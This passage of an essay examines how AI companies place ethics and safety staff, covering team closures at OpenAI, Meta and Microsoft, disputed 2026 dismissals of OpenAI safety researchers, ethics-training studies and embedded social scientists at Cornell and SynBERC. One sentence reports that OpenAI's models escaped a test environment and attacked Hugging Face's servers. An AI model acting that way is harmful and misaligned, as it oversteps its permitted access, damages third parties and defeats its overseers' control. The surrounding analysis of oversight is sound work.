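Business Insider had reported earlier that year that layoffs had reduced the team to a shell, and that it had to negotiate at length with other departments before it could act on its ideas. If so, the move might have helped the remaining members, since they now worked beside the engineers whose agreement they needed. That would depend on what their new managers asked them to do, which Meta has not described.

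### OpenAI's Mission Alignment and Preparedness teams

OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024, four months after dissolving its Superalignment team. The seven-person team was meant to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, benefits all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed the closure in February 2026. OpenAI transferred all seven employees to other teams and called the change a routine reorganisation. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* (Panda, 2026) reports that he still described his aim in the new role in the words of the mission. He had left the company by August.

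The Mission Alignment case is weak evidence about independent checking, because the team was not set up to test models or approve releases. OpenAI's Preparedness team is a better case, because it assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, weeks after the company's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

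OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Neither side disputes that OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior staff. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

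TNW criticises the change but also gives the case for it. A central team's warnings can go unread, and a biologist who works beside the model's developers may learn of a problem sooner. But nobody outside the company can now name one team responsible for the overall judgement. In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold that the company calls critical. Somebody there could therefore still slow development over a safety concern, but OpenAI has not said who made the decision or whether the old Preparedness staff took part.

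### Telling embedding from removal

Companies, including Microsoft and Meta, have often described these changes as moves towards the product. OpenAI used similar language about its Model Behavior team in 2025 and about Preparedness in 2026. For Mission Alignment, it said only that the staff were going to other teams. Of these companies, only Google kept its team, which it put under a new leader.

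The description may well be accurate, but a company would say the same thing if it wanted to wind down the work without a dispute, so the announcement alone isn't enough to show whether it is true. Four other facts would help.

Headcount is the easiest measure of safety work to ask for and to misread. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at the company had once worked on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. In 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in court that about 200 people there work on safety (Lopatto and Field, 2026, The Verge). The workforce may have grown, but the two men were also counting different people. Kolter included the staff who build guardrails and those who write the Model Spec. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, uses yet another count, guessing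 that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A useful figure would be the number of safety staff who, a year after a reorganisation, still spent most of their time on the same problems.

The reporting line shows who decides these researchers' pay. A Meta researcher who moved to the generative AI group began reporting to a manager who had products to ship. OpenAI says its risk leads report to the head of safety, so that change looks less like removal than the headlines implied. But since OpenAI merged safety into research, the head of safety has worked in the same division as the people who build the models.

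The power to delay a release is the most telling of the four, but the closures are awkward evidence for both sides. As far as public accounts show, none of the teams at Google, Microsoft and Meta had that power, and neither did Mission Alignment, so closing them didn't take it away. At OpenAI the power belongs to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and Kolter testified that the committee has formally used it. His testimony gives some support to the independence argument, though a committee that meets periodically can't review the small choices that engineers make every day.

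The last clue is publications, because outsiders can notice when a separate research team stops publishing papers. Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI, and that this had a "chilling effect". OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions. A fall in publications can also be innocent, since researchers who join a product team to improve the product have less time to write. It is stronger evidence when the number of researchers and their power over releases have also fallen.

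None of the four companies has published this information for the periods before and after its reorganisations. Outsiders have had to rely on leaks and resignations, from which they learn more about unhappy staff than about staff who moved to a product team and found the work went better.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

A company can also dismiss individual safety researchers. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed it to three of the company's oversight and advisory bodies, among them the board's Safety and Security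 Committee.

OpenAI answered the next day that the three had committed a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

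The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also warned that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals was making colleagues afraid to disagree openly, and it urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in. OpenAI did give METR deep access that year to review its oversight of its own AI agents, and then widened its monitoring.

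Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what information the three researchers shared and with whom. If OpenAI's account is correct, even independent teams can't be immune from dismissal, because any company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets. If the researchers' account is correct, OpenAI dismissed them for doing their jobs. In either case, OpenAI investigated its own employees, decided the outcome and announced it before the researchers wrote to the oversight bodies.

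European Union law partly addresses this problem at banks, which can't remove their head of risk management without prior approval from the board members who supervise their executives. An AI company could adopt the same rule for its head of safety, and perhaps let more junior safety staff appeal a dismissal to the board's safety committee before it takes effect. Someone with less at stake would then judge a dispute like this one, though the safeguards themselves wouldn't determine who was right.

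### Easy to ignore, easy to close

Critics of separate teams think the record shows a flaw in the design, because a team outside the product has to persuade people who are free to go ahead without it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave an example in 2026 when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to NeuronFeed, she said that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, Piedmont Exedra notes, and the example suited his case. It still illustrates the problem, since a review board can't protect anyone if a company launches the product before the board has finished its review.

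Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had a similar complaint. Its members wrote a memo warning that an image generator planned for Bing could damage artists' livelihoods, and suggested safeguards such as blocking prompts that named living artists. Employees told Platformer that the company began testing the tool with the public without adopting their suggestions. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the memo. Even by Microsoft's account, the team could only make recommendations, and other people decided how much of its advice to take.

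Separate teams are also easy to close, because an executive can cut a team's separate budget without delaying the product. Removing the philosophers who write a model's constitution would cause more trouble, because the engineers who train the model would need someone else to write it. Embedded staff whose work engineers depend on have protection that reviewers seldom have.

Defenders can reply that people at least notice when a named team closes. Employees leak the news, reporters ask for an explanation, and the company has to give one. If three product groups each lay off their only ethicist in an ordinary round of cuts, probably nobody outside the company will hear of it. The advantage is real but modest, since publicity did not save any of the teams described here.

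Supporters of separate teams can also fairly say that the teams that closed never had the budget, reporting line and power to delay that the argument calls for. But it is unclear why a company would give a team all three. NASA made its reforms after 14 astronauts had died in two accidents, and banks keep separate risk, compliance and audit teams partly because regulators require them. AI companies have mostly been free to decide how much authority to give such teams, and the teams they created were mostly advisory.

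A separate function is weakest when it consists of one person. Chloé Bakalar, who had worked on Meta's Responsible AI team, at first as an embedded ethicist, joined OpenAI in August 2025 and was reportedly its only dedicated ethicist. She left at the end of July 2026, and OpenAI had not named a replacement when *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported her departure. A company spokesperson said that no single person or team at OpenAI is responsible for AI ethics, and that several research teams deal with it as they build the models (凤凰网, *OpenAI伦理主管Chloé Bakalar悄然离职，在岗不到一年*, 2026).

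## The case for making ethics and safety every engineer's job

OpenAI says that no single person or team there is responsible for AI ethics. Some people think this arrangement is right in principle, even if it can sound like an excuse, because they want ethics and safety to be part of every engineer's job. They argue that specialists can make matters worse, because engineers stop looking for a problem themselves when they know an ethicist is dealing with it. Embedding the ethicist in the team doesn't help if the engineers still leave the problem to her.

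One argument is that engineers far outnumber ethicists and are there whenever someone chooses a filter, a reward or a test. In the invented chatbot case, an engineer trained to check what else a filter removes could have kept the helpful forum threads about despair without waiting for the psychologist. Another is that engineers keep what they have learned even if their company closes its ethics team, which can happen in a day and has happened at several companies.

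Some people do leave the problem to others. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, most of them in software development. Asked how they dealt with ethical concerns about data, one member of security staff replied that this was "handled by other areas". Asked whether the company assessed ethical risks, a requirements analyst wrote that "another unit is responsible". Two remarks can't show how common the attitude is, or that hiring specialists caused it.

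### Ethics inside computing courses

Engineers' ethics training can start at university. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme brings philosophers into ordinary computing courses. A philosopher and the course's teacher plan a session or two on an ethical problem that the technical material raises. For example, students learning to build a recommendation system might also discuss what it should recommend. This is meant to help students see such questions as part of engineering, which a separate ethics course might not do.

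*Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (Madaio, Kapania and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of nearly 200 AI and machine learning courses. Only 12% mentioned an ethics topic in the syllabus, and those courses left it to the last few weeks, "as time allows".

Harvard's early evaluations relied mainly on student surveys, in which most respondents said they found the ethics sessions interesting. So students will accept ethics teaching in a computing course. But the case for training engineers depends on whether graduates build anything differently when they face a deadline years later, and these surveys can't show that.

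University courses also come too late for people already at work. Madaio and colleagues interviewed 16 AI practitioners and 24 people who develop training for them. Few had learned about ethics in computing courses. Most had taught themselves at work by searching for material, asking colleagues and following well-known researchers on social media. One pointed out that a newcomer might not know whether to search the company's resources for "responsible AI", "fairness" or "human-centered ML". The materials they found tended to focus on things an engineer can calculate or on completing the company's procedures. All 16 practitioners already had some experience of responsible AI, so a typical engineer has probably learned less.

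### Champions, checklists and tools

Companies also try to reach engineers through champions in their product teams, some of them volunteers and others with a formal role. A champion knows the team's code and deadlines, which makes her advice easier to take. But her colleagues may start leaving the problem to her as they would to a specialist, and she has less time for it than a specialist would. Malone-Gawu interviewed AI practitioners about bias for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), and one said, "You end up being the conscience in the room, and that gets heavy."

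Other methods involve the whole team. Google's Moral Imagination workshops do this through discussion, but checklists and templates take fewer resources. Microsoft's impact assessment template lists fairness goals, and the team writes down who might be affected, which groups to prioritise and how the system might affect them. A team that thinks a goal doesn't apply enters "N/A", so the form works best for engineers who already suspect a problem.

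*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* describes what happened to such templates at the technology organisation its researchers observed in 2023. The governance team had provided training and personal coaching along with the templates. One data scientist filled in the part about data sources, which she needed for her own work, and skipped the part on fairness. Another team completed its templates after the work was over, to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately said the project had none. The researchers suspect that news coverage is partly responsible, because engineers who associate AI ethics with race and gender may assume that a system involving neither raises no ethical issues.

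### An experiment with non-champions

The researchers then tested a way to engage people who are not champions. They built a tool that uses GPT-4o to write short stories about harm that an engineer's own system might cause. The tool looks for people the engineer is likely to have overlooked, rewrites predictable plots and selects the most severe results. In one story, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift eventually breaks down and traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

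People who don't care about AI ethics rarely volunteer for studies of it, so the advertisements mentioned only the evaluation of machine learning. The researchers also screened out applicants with a strong interest in responsible AI, but five of the 29 people whose results they could use still turned out to be champions.

Each participant completed two sections of a fairness assessment for one of their own projects, the first without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned each person either two of the surprising stories or two plain ones that GPT-4o had written from a simple prompt.

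People given plain stories spent an average of 7.5 minutes on the first section and 8.3 on the second. Those given surprising stories spent 5.4 minutes on the first and 16.6 on the second. They also identified an average of 1.38 categories of harm they had not listed before, compared with 0.31 in the other group. One participant had dismissed responsible AI as irrelevant to code generation and listed no harms in the first section. After reading the surprising stories, this person conceded that a model could fit English too closely and serve other users badly.

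Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the stories probably caused most of the difference. But the tripling exaggerates it, because the group given surprising stories had been quicker on the first section. On the second section alone, that group spent twice as long as the other, which is a fairer comparison. Some of the extra time was also spent reading the stories. One participant asked for more and spent 31 minutes on five of them. A researcher was also present while participants thought aloud, which makes a task harder to skip than a form at work.

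Because the tool prioritises severe harms over likely ones, an engineer might prepare for a dramatic accident and miss a common but less dramatic fault. GPT-4o, acting as judge, also rated fewer of the surprising stories relevant to the system (89%, compared with 98% of the plain ones).

The researchers also wrote to 25 participants two months later, and nine replied. The six who had read surprising stories described changes such as stricter data checks, while the three from the other group reported few or no changes. People who had changed something were probably more likely to answer, so the replies are weak evidence of lasting effects.

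The five champions identified harms about equally well with either kind of story. If that holds more widely, many trials of ethics tools overstate how well the tools work, because the trials tend to attract volunteers who would have thought about the harms anyway. A checklist that works for these volunteers may not work for the rest of the team.

### What people in different roles know

Baldwin and colleagues found little sign that engineers know less about ethics than their co-workers, a gap that training would be the obvious way to close. Of their 414 respondents, 307 had experience of developing AI. Of those 307, 92% said they were at least somewhat familiar with data protection and privacy, the best-known principle. The least-known principle, democracy and the rule of law, was familiar to 76%.

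Managers claimed the most familiarity with the principles and security staff the least, except on privacy and preventing harm. But these differences between roles could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Role made a clear difference only to familiarity with governance initiatives, such as the European Union's AI Act and the US government's AI risk framework (p = 0.0008). Managers again came first, while testers and security staff came last. Training on rules and standards might therefore help more than another course on principles.

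These are self-ratings, and someone can feel familiar with fairness without knowing how to test for it. About 68% said they always or often considered ethics principles in their work, a much more positive picture than the researchers saw in 2023. One AI researcher said of the ethics statements in academic papers, "Honestly I lie", and repeated the same two sentences each time, saying that the work posed no risk. The survey recruited through a paid research platform and online forums, and many respondents built products on other companies' models, so engineers who train the largest models may answer differently.

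### Everyone's job and no one's

The standard objection is that if every engineer is responsible for ethics, no one in particular will take responsibility for it. A consultant interviewed by Malone-Gawu said, "If ethics isn't someone's job from day one, it becomes nobody's job at all." The head of AI governance at a financial company made the same point in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, which draws on more than 20 interviews. The company responded by naming an ethics lead for each project, so that everyone knew whom to tell about a problem.

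Both remarks come from people whose work involves overseeing or advising on AI, so they have some stake in the conclusion. Still, the reasoning is sound, because an engineer who notices something odd can assume a colleague has already reported it, and the colleague can assume the same.

Baldwin and colleagues found that companies spread responsibility for ethics widely. They asked 61 managers who was responsible for making sure that teams followed ethics principles, and allowed more than one answer. About 64% chose the development team, 64% upper management, 43% an ethics committee and 43% the legal team. Managers named two groups on average. Shared responsibility can work if each group has a distinct task, but otherwise each can blame the others.

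Deadlines make this worse. "We're rewarded for shipping the model," one practitioner told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. A data scientist in Malone-Gawu's study said that people who see a bias can point it out but must still deliver the product. Training them to recognise more problems won't give them time to fix those problems.

### The fall in ethics posts

If companies were passing this work from specialists to engineers, specialist posts would decline while engineering jobs took on new duties. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Deb Donig, a research fellow at All Tech Is Human, an organisation with a job board for the field, writes that ethics-focused posts fell from 58% of responsible-technology jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025. By then, technical posts focused on compliance and regulation made up 66%. She sees this as a retreat from asking what companies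 should build.

The figures depend heavily on how Donig classified the jobs, which she doesn't explain in the article that gives the percentages. Her *Navigating the Complex Field of Responsible Tech* distinguishes technical work on products, policy and regulatory work, and "ethical technology", which is rooted in philosophy. Her examples of ethics-focused posts are AI ethicists, algorithmic auditors and diversity specialists. An auditor who tests models could equally count as technical, and a fall in diversity hiring alone would reduce the ethics share. The 66% group seems to combine technical and regulatory work, which her *The State of Responsible, Ethical, and Public Interest Tech Jobs* treats as separate categories in an analysis of 847 AI job advertisements. The wider project covers more than 5,700 advertisements, according to her *Introducing the Responsible Technology Workforce Series*.

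The percentages also depend on the total number of posts, which has changed. If the number of ethics posts had stayed the same while the total grew about sevenfold, their share would still have fallen from 58% to 8%. The count is therefore good evidence that employers now advertise a different mix of jobs, but it is a poor guide to how many ethics posts have disappeared.

There is also little sign that ordinary engineering jobs have absorbed ethics and safety work. Jack Kennedy, an economist at the jobs site Indeed, told the recruitment publication Onrec that about 1% of AI job advertisements mentioned responsible AI, up from almost none in 2019. In the United States, Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) found the phrase in 3.5% of advertisements for AI-related legal jobs, one of the highest shares, and less often in those for software developers. Few employers seem to look for this skill when they hire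 engineers, though a job can involve duties that its advertisement leaves out.

### When the approach could work

The approach is most plausible when engineers have specific tasks. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes a healthcare analytics company whose teams helped write an ethics checklist and built it into their release software. Before deploying a model, they must validate it on the training data, consult stakeholders and record foreseeable harms. By contrast, a data scientist at a financial institution said that they and their colleagues had a free fairness toolkit but didn't use it because they had no guidance on when or how to do so.

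Managers also have to reward the work. A Nordic energy company added "impact awareness" to its performance reviews, so that data scientists got credit for taking part in fairness audits or raising a difficult trade-off. These examples come from the companies' own staff, who gave no measurements of whether the models improved.

Finally, engineers need specialists they can ask. When Baldwin and colleagues asked developers what would help, 60% chose guidelines and 55% chose working with ethicists and legal experts. Continuing education came last, at 39%. An engineer on the invented chatbot can run a required set of conversations about suicide, and a good manager will support her if the model fails. But when two answers look kind and she can't tell which is safer, she needs the psychologist. Training may even increase the demand for specialists, since engineers who know what to look for will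 have more questions.

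## The view that power matters more than placement

Suppose an engineer on the invented chatbot asks the psychologist which of two answers is safer for a user in despair, and she recommends the second. The product manager keeps the first because users rate it higher. Her advice was sound and timely, but it changed nothing. Sceptics about placement think this is the usual outcome. They believe influence depends on the power to spend money, delay a release or overrule a manager, and that someone with none of these powers will change little, whichever team they sit with.

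Some sceptics add that embedding can make things worse. A company with an ethicist on its engineering team can mention her to regulators, customers and job applicants, even if it rejects most of what she recommends. This is a form of co-optation, in which an organisation absorbs its critics, gains legitimacy from their presence and goes on making the same decisions. It can happen without anyone planning it. For example, a manager may hire an ethicist because he wants her advice, then find each piece of it too expensive to follow.

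Two placements in American laboratories in the 2000s are useful tests of this view because they gave social scientists much of the access that advocates of embedding ask for.

### Ana Viseu at Cornell

The Cornell NanoScale Facility is a shared laboratory that exists to give other researchers the equipment and training to build structures measured in billionths of a metre, rather than to do research itself. In 2003 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government research funder, invited bids to run a national network of such laboratories. It asked bidders to list the social and ethical issues that would concern them and to plan for cooperation between engineers and social scientists. The Cornell facility led the winning bid, which promised to embed several social scientists in the network. Ana Viseu was finishing a doctorate when she took the post at Cornell in 2004, and she stayed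 until 2007.

In *Caring for nanotechnology?*, Viseu (2015) recalls that the director began her job interview by asking whether it was too early to study the social implications of nanotechnology, and then asked her to name them. She suspected that hiring someone like her hadn't been his idea. At her first staff meeting, she learned that she was the "ethics coordinator". She told her new colleagues that she was a social scientist, not an ethicist, and wanted to study how the facility worked and find new ways to collaborate with them.

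Viseu's employers wanted her to do other work. She went to weekly staff meetings, led tours of the cleanroom, helped to organise events and built a website on the social and ethical issues of nanotechnology. The website had to include a database of publications. Viseu objected that other groups already maintained such lists and would do it better, but she found that the requirement was not negotiable. A funder could easily measure the database, and the website was always the main item about her work in reports for the NSF's yearly reviews.

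Viseu spent three nights in the cleanroom learning to make nanoscale structures so that she could understand her colleagues' work. The engineers became friendlier. The director was pleased and planned to list her visits in the annual report as outreach, the term for teaching the public about nanotechnology. Viseu realised that the facility saw her partly as an employee and partly as a sympathetic outsider whom it had educated.

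She controlled very little. She did write the website's introduction, in which she explained that nobody could list nanotechnology's social and ethical issues in advance, and the text stayed online for years after she left. Staff did not take up her other suggestions. When they were planning training videos for the equipment, she proposed asking users what they found difficult. Everyone went quiet, and the manager eventually offered to talk to users who were "accommodating". She and her supervisor sent two readings on the social side of science to 81 undergraduates, and the director came to her desk to say that he disliked them. After she gave a talk based on her observations at the facility, he said at a staff meeting that people should be careful what they said in front of her. Before she left, she asked for a copy of the funding proposal that had created her job, and the facility refused.

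The facility had about 30 full-time staff, a budget of more than $5 million and equipment worth over $100 million. It had one social scientist. The director told her that 95% of the budget went to infrastructure: "That's why there's only one of you and not 5 of you."

Viseu concluded that posts like hers are "designed to fail". The laboratory wanted someone to look after the social side of nanotechnology without disturbing the technical side. It paid her salary, chose her main product and reported on her work to the funder. She recommended hiring teams instead of one or two people, paying them with money that the laboratory doesn't control, letting them choose their own work, and asking their peers to evaluate it.

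Ideally, Viseu would give social scientists more funding with no duty to integrate. Since she thinks that unlikely, she would build on the structure of ELSI, the Human Genome Project's ethics programme, which had its own administration and grants. Advocates of embedding treat ELSI as the failure that embedding was supposed to correct. Viseu agrees that it lacked independence, but points out that it funded important critical scholarship, and she doubts that nanotechnology's integrated programmes did the same.

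Some evidence supports her suspicion that the field wanted legitimacy. Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, two architects of the US nanotechnology programme, wrote in 2001 that input from social scientists might increase the technology's benefits "while reducing the possibility of debilitating public controversies". That aim isn't necessarily cynical, because a laboratory can avoid a controversy by fixing whatever would have caused it, but it can also try to avoid one by pointing to a database.

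This is one person's account, published eight years after she left, and it doesn't include the director's version. Viseu concedes that he may have disliked the readings simply because he preferred practical examples to theory. She and the facility also disagreed about the job. She wanted to study the facility's culture, but it wanted someone who could tell engineers which issues to consider. The facility mainly served other people's projects, so even a powerful social scientist there might have had few decisions about nanotechnology to influence. Other embedded humanists have reported better results.

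Viseu thought the arrangement had failed, but when she announced that she was leaving, the management asked her to stay for another six months. Her employers apparently wanted the arrangement to continue, which fits the co-optation argument particularly well.

### Human Practices at SynBERC

The Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), led by the University of California, Berkeley, gave its social scientists a much stronger position on paper. Synthetic biologists try to use standard biological parts to build organisms with useful new functions. SynBERC began in 2006 with NSF money and soon had three technical research programmes and a fourth, Human Practices, which studied how synthetic biology might affect medicine, security, energy and the environment. Paul Rabinow, a Berkeley anthropologist, headed Human Practices and worked closely with Gaymon Bennett.

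Rabinow and Bennett (2007), in *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, described ethics as a "co-equal" part of the centre. They proposed that biologists, ethicists and anthropologists work on shared problems, and that all of them be willing to change their basic working habits. The centre would keep asking whether its science helped people to live well, which Rabinow and Bennett called "flourishing" and warned against confusing with technical improvement. They did not want to be advisers or inspectors, or to repeat ELSI, which they thought dealt mainly with the consequences of research that scientists had already chosen to do.

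Rabinow and Bennett described what followed in a 2012 book, *Designing Human Practices*. According to a sympathetic review by Sharp (2012), *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*, the biologists met their concerns with dismissal, lack of interest and sometimes open hostility. According to Balmer and Bulpin's review in *Tecnoscienza*, Rabinow and Bennett blamed mismatched expectations, because others at the centre still wanted something like ELSI (research on ethical, legal and social implications). Rabinow and Bennett also traced the resistance to how the centre divided its money and how the NSF managed the grant. Viseu adds that, by their account, they were the only participants who depended on SynBERC for all their funding.

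Security caused the most public disagreement. GMWatch's *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011), a campaign site's copy of a New York Times article by Jennifer Gollan, includes both sides. Rabinow feared that someone could use publicly available DNA sequences to build a deadly virus. He said that in memos, papers and private conversations with the centre's director, Jay Keasling, he had proposed practical ways to improve security and prepare for a disaster, and that the centre had largely ignored his proposals.

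In March 2010 the NSF reported that some of the centre's work on security and risk seemed "primarily observational in nature rather than proactive and developmental", and recommended a change of leadership. Six months later Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer who was already SynBERC's strategic director, replaced Rabinow as head of the programme. Rabinow stayed on as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011, calling the centre's scientists "profoundly irresponsible". Three of his doctoral students also left.

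The centre's leaders said Rabinow had not done his job. Keasling said Rabinow failed to communicate what he wanted to do and then failed to do it. Keasling also thought it "kind of far-fetched" that a terrorist would order customised genetic sequences from a company. Kevin Costa, the administrative director, said Rabinow never produced a practical handbook that the biologists or their industrial partners could understand. The partners had also asked for advice on how to talk to the public after a disaster, and Costa said they never got it. Rabinow replied that his work was not hard to understand and that a communication plan was not his responsibility.

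Outsiders can't easily tell who was right, and the NSF declined to explain its recommendation. Keasling's complaint about communication is at least plausible, since even Balmer and Bulpin, who admire the group's ideas, call the book conceptually dense and warn that readers need to know the earlier papers. But Costa's defence supports the argument about power. He said the centre had wanted to carry out the security proposals but had no "champion" to lead them, whether Keasling or Rabinow. Keasling ran the centre and could presumably have told the biologists to take part, while Rabinow could only try to persuade them.

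Human Practices therefore had a team, which was one of the things Viseu asked for, but it had no independent money. The article puts Rabinow's pay at about $723,000 over five years, roughly 3% of the $23.3 million the NSF had granted the centre. The NSF had the most power of anyone involved. It had required SynBERC to study ethics and security, and it then used that power to call for the removal of the person doing so.

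The centre kept working on the subject. *Synberc (Synthetic Biology Research Center)*, a history from the centre's successor organisation, EBRC, describes a later Policy & Practices group that worked on biosafety and biosecurity, environmental regulation, ownership and leadership training. This was closer to the practical help that the NSF and the industrial partners had wanted, and very different from asking biologists to rethink how they worked. Rabinow and Bennett concluded that they had made a Faustian bargain, and they advised other scholars to stay "adjacent" to the projects they study.

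### Interviews inside AI companies, 2019 to 2023

Ethics staff at AI companies have described similar problems. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States, in late 2019. Fourteen worked on responsible AI alone, and eleven did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Several interviewees said colleagues listened to them because they were senior. One volunteer, a data scientist, described seeing ethical problems but having no say: "More senior people are making the decisions."

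Most of these organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. Some staff used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

The interviews also revealed a difficulty with embedding, because people inside product teams often had to describe their achievements using the team's usual measures, such as clicks, new users and the rate at which customers left. If the invented chatbot's managers judge the psychologist by how long users keep talking, she will look bad whenever she persuades a lonely man to phone a friend.

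Rakova and colleagues then presented their early findings at a workshop, where 13 small groups discussed how an imaginary AI company could do better. Several groups wanted people at many levels to be able to veto AI systems, including protected whistleblowers, oversight committees, investors and board members. They thought nobody should be able to overrule a decision to stop. The attendees were already interested in responsible AI and had no product to release. A real company in which so many people could permanently stop a project would probably finish very few, but the groups had identified a power that the interviewed staff lacked.

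Ali and colleagues found that staff who tried to stop a product without the power to do so risked their careers. They held 21 interviews with current or former ethics staff and four with people who worked in machine learning but not on ethics. Product managers controlled the time and money that ethics staff needed, so the staff had to win their goodwill. One woman who had argued for slowing a product down said that being "very loud" about it was risky because the company's process didn't provide for it.

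Dave, as the study calls him, had started the AI ethics work at his company. He left because he expected that if a serious problem came up around a launch, he would be the one to notice it and have to blow the whistle. "I realized there were really no protections in place for me", he said. Several people thought the risk was greater for women and members of ethnic minorities, who in one interviewee's experience were also the most committed to the work. Many cited Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as an example.

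One of the four outsiders, a director at a large technology company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. An embedded ethicist might have raised the problem with him, but he showed no sign of wanting to hear about it.

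*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews, held between February and July 2023, with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Ethics staff could make progress when they found an argument that product teams already accepted. One interviewee had belonged to a team with its own engineers, designers and product managers. "But we didn't have a product", this person said, so the team had to find other people's products to work on. The product teams that let them in were often those where somebody happened to care about fairness.

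The arguments that worked best in these negotiations were that a change would help the company comply with present or future regulation, or that it would improve the product. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees used the product argument so consistently that she rarely mentioned "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers. These tactics produced results including standard release procedures and reusable testing tools, but they didn't work for concerns unrelated to compliance or quality. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of something that a company can release.

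The psychologist could use the quality argument to fix answers that sound cold or repetitive. It would help her much less if she thought the company shouldn't sell companionship to isolated people. Several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had faced a version of this problem, where the right solution was to leave AI out of the feature rather than improve the model.

A common weakness of these studies is that nearly all their participants worked on responsible AI, so they describe product teams mostly from the viewpoint of people those teams had frustrated. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The sample could be skewed either way, since people with better experiences may have been less keen to talk, or people with worse ones more afraid to.

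### What newer studies add

The interviews are three to seven years old, and companies have since created more formal posts and procedures. Deng and colleagues found recent examples of steering committees, compulsory checklists and risk limits that a system must meet before release. At some companies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. Staff who can cite such rules depend less on charm than the people in the earlier interviews did.

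More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development, a complaint that has persisted while job titles have improved. Those studies date from 2019 to 2025 and include the one by Rakova and colleagues, so the total is not independent confirmation. It also reflects how often researchers heard the complaint, not how many companies it was true of.

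Product managers may have less power than their colleagues suggest. Ethics staff and engineers usually describe them as gatekeepers who decide whether a product ships. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in similar jobs about generative AI. The managers saw themselves as "guardrails" who apply standards set by their superiors but do not make independent ethical decisions.

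Staff could take some measures without management's support, such as reviewing their own team's work or setting rules to protect private data. More expensive measures, such as audits or delaying a release, required the organisation's backing. Where leaders were committed and the company had clear principles, some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely.

Product managers have a reason to understate their power, because people with less power attract less blame. The survey also can't show that committed leaders caused the better practices, since careful companies may attract both careful leaders and careful managers. And the study included people who only used AI tools at work, so its findings are not specific to the companies that train the largest models. But if the managers are even partly right about how little power they have, embedding an ethicist with them still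 leaves the ethicist some distance from the person who makes the decision.

*Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) proposes ways to give social workers more authority in the technology industry. It cites interviews in which even fairly powerful software engineers could not resolve their own ethical concerns, and it concludes that concern "without decision authority" does not determine how a system behaves. It suggests product management as the job that best fits a social worker's training. It also recommends posts in organisations that use AI systems, where social workers could take part in release decisions without first being hired as engineers. Given Smith and colleagues' evidence, product management may give social workers less authority than the paper implies.

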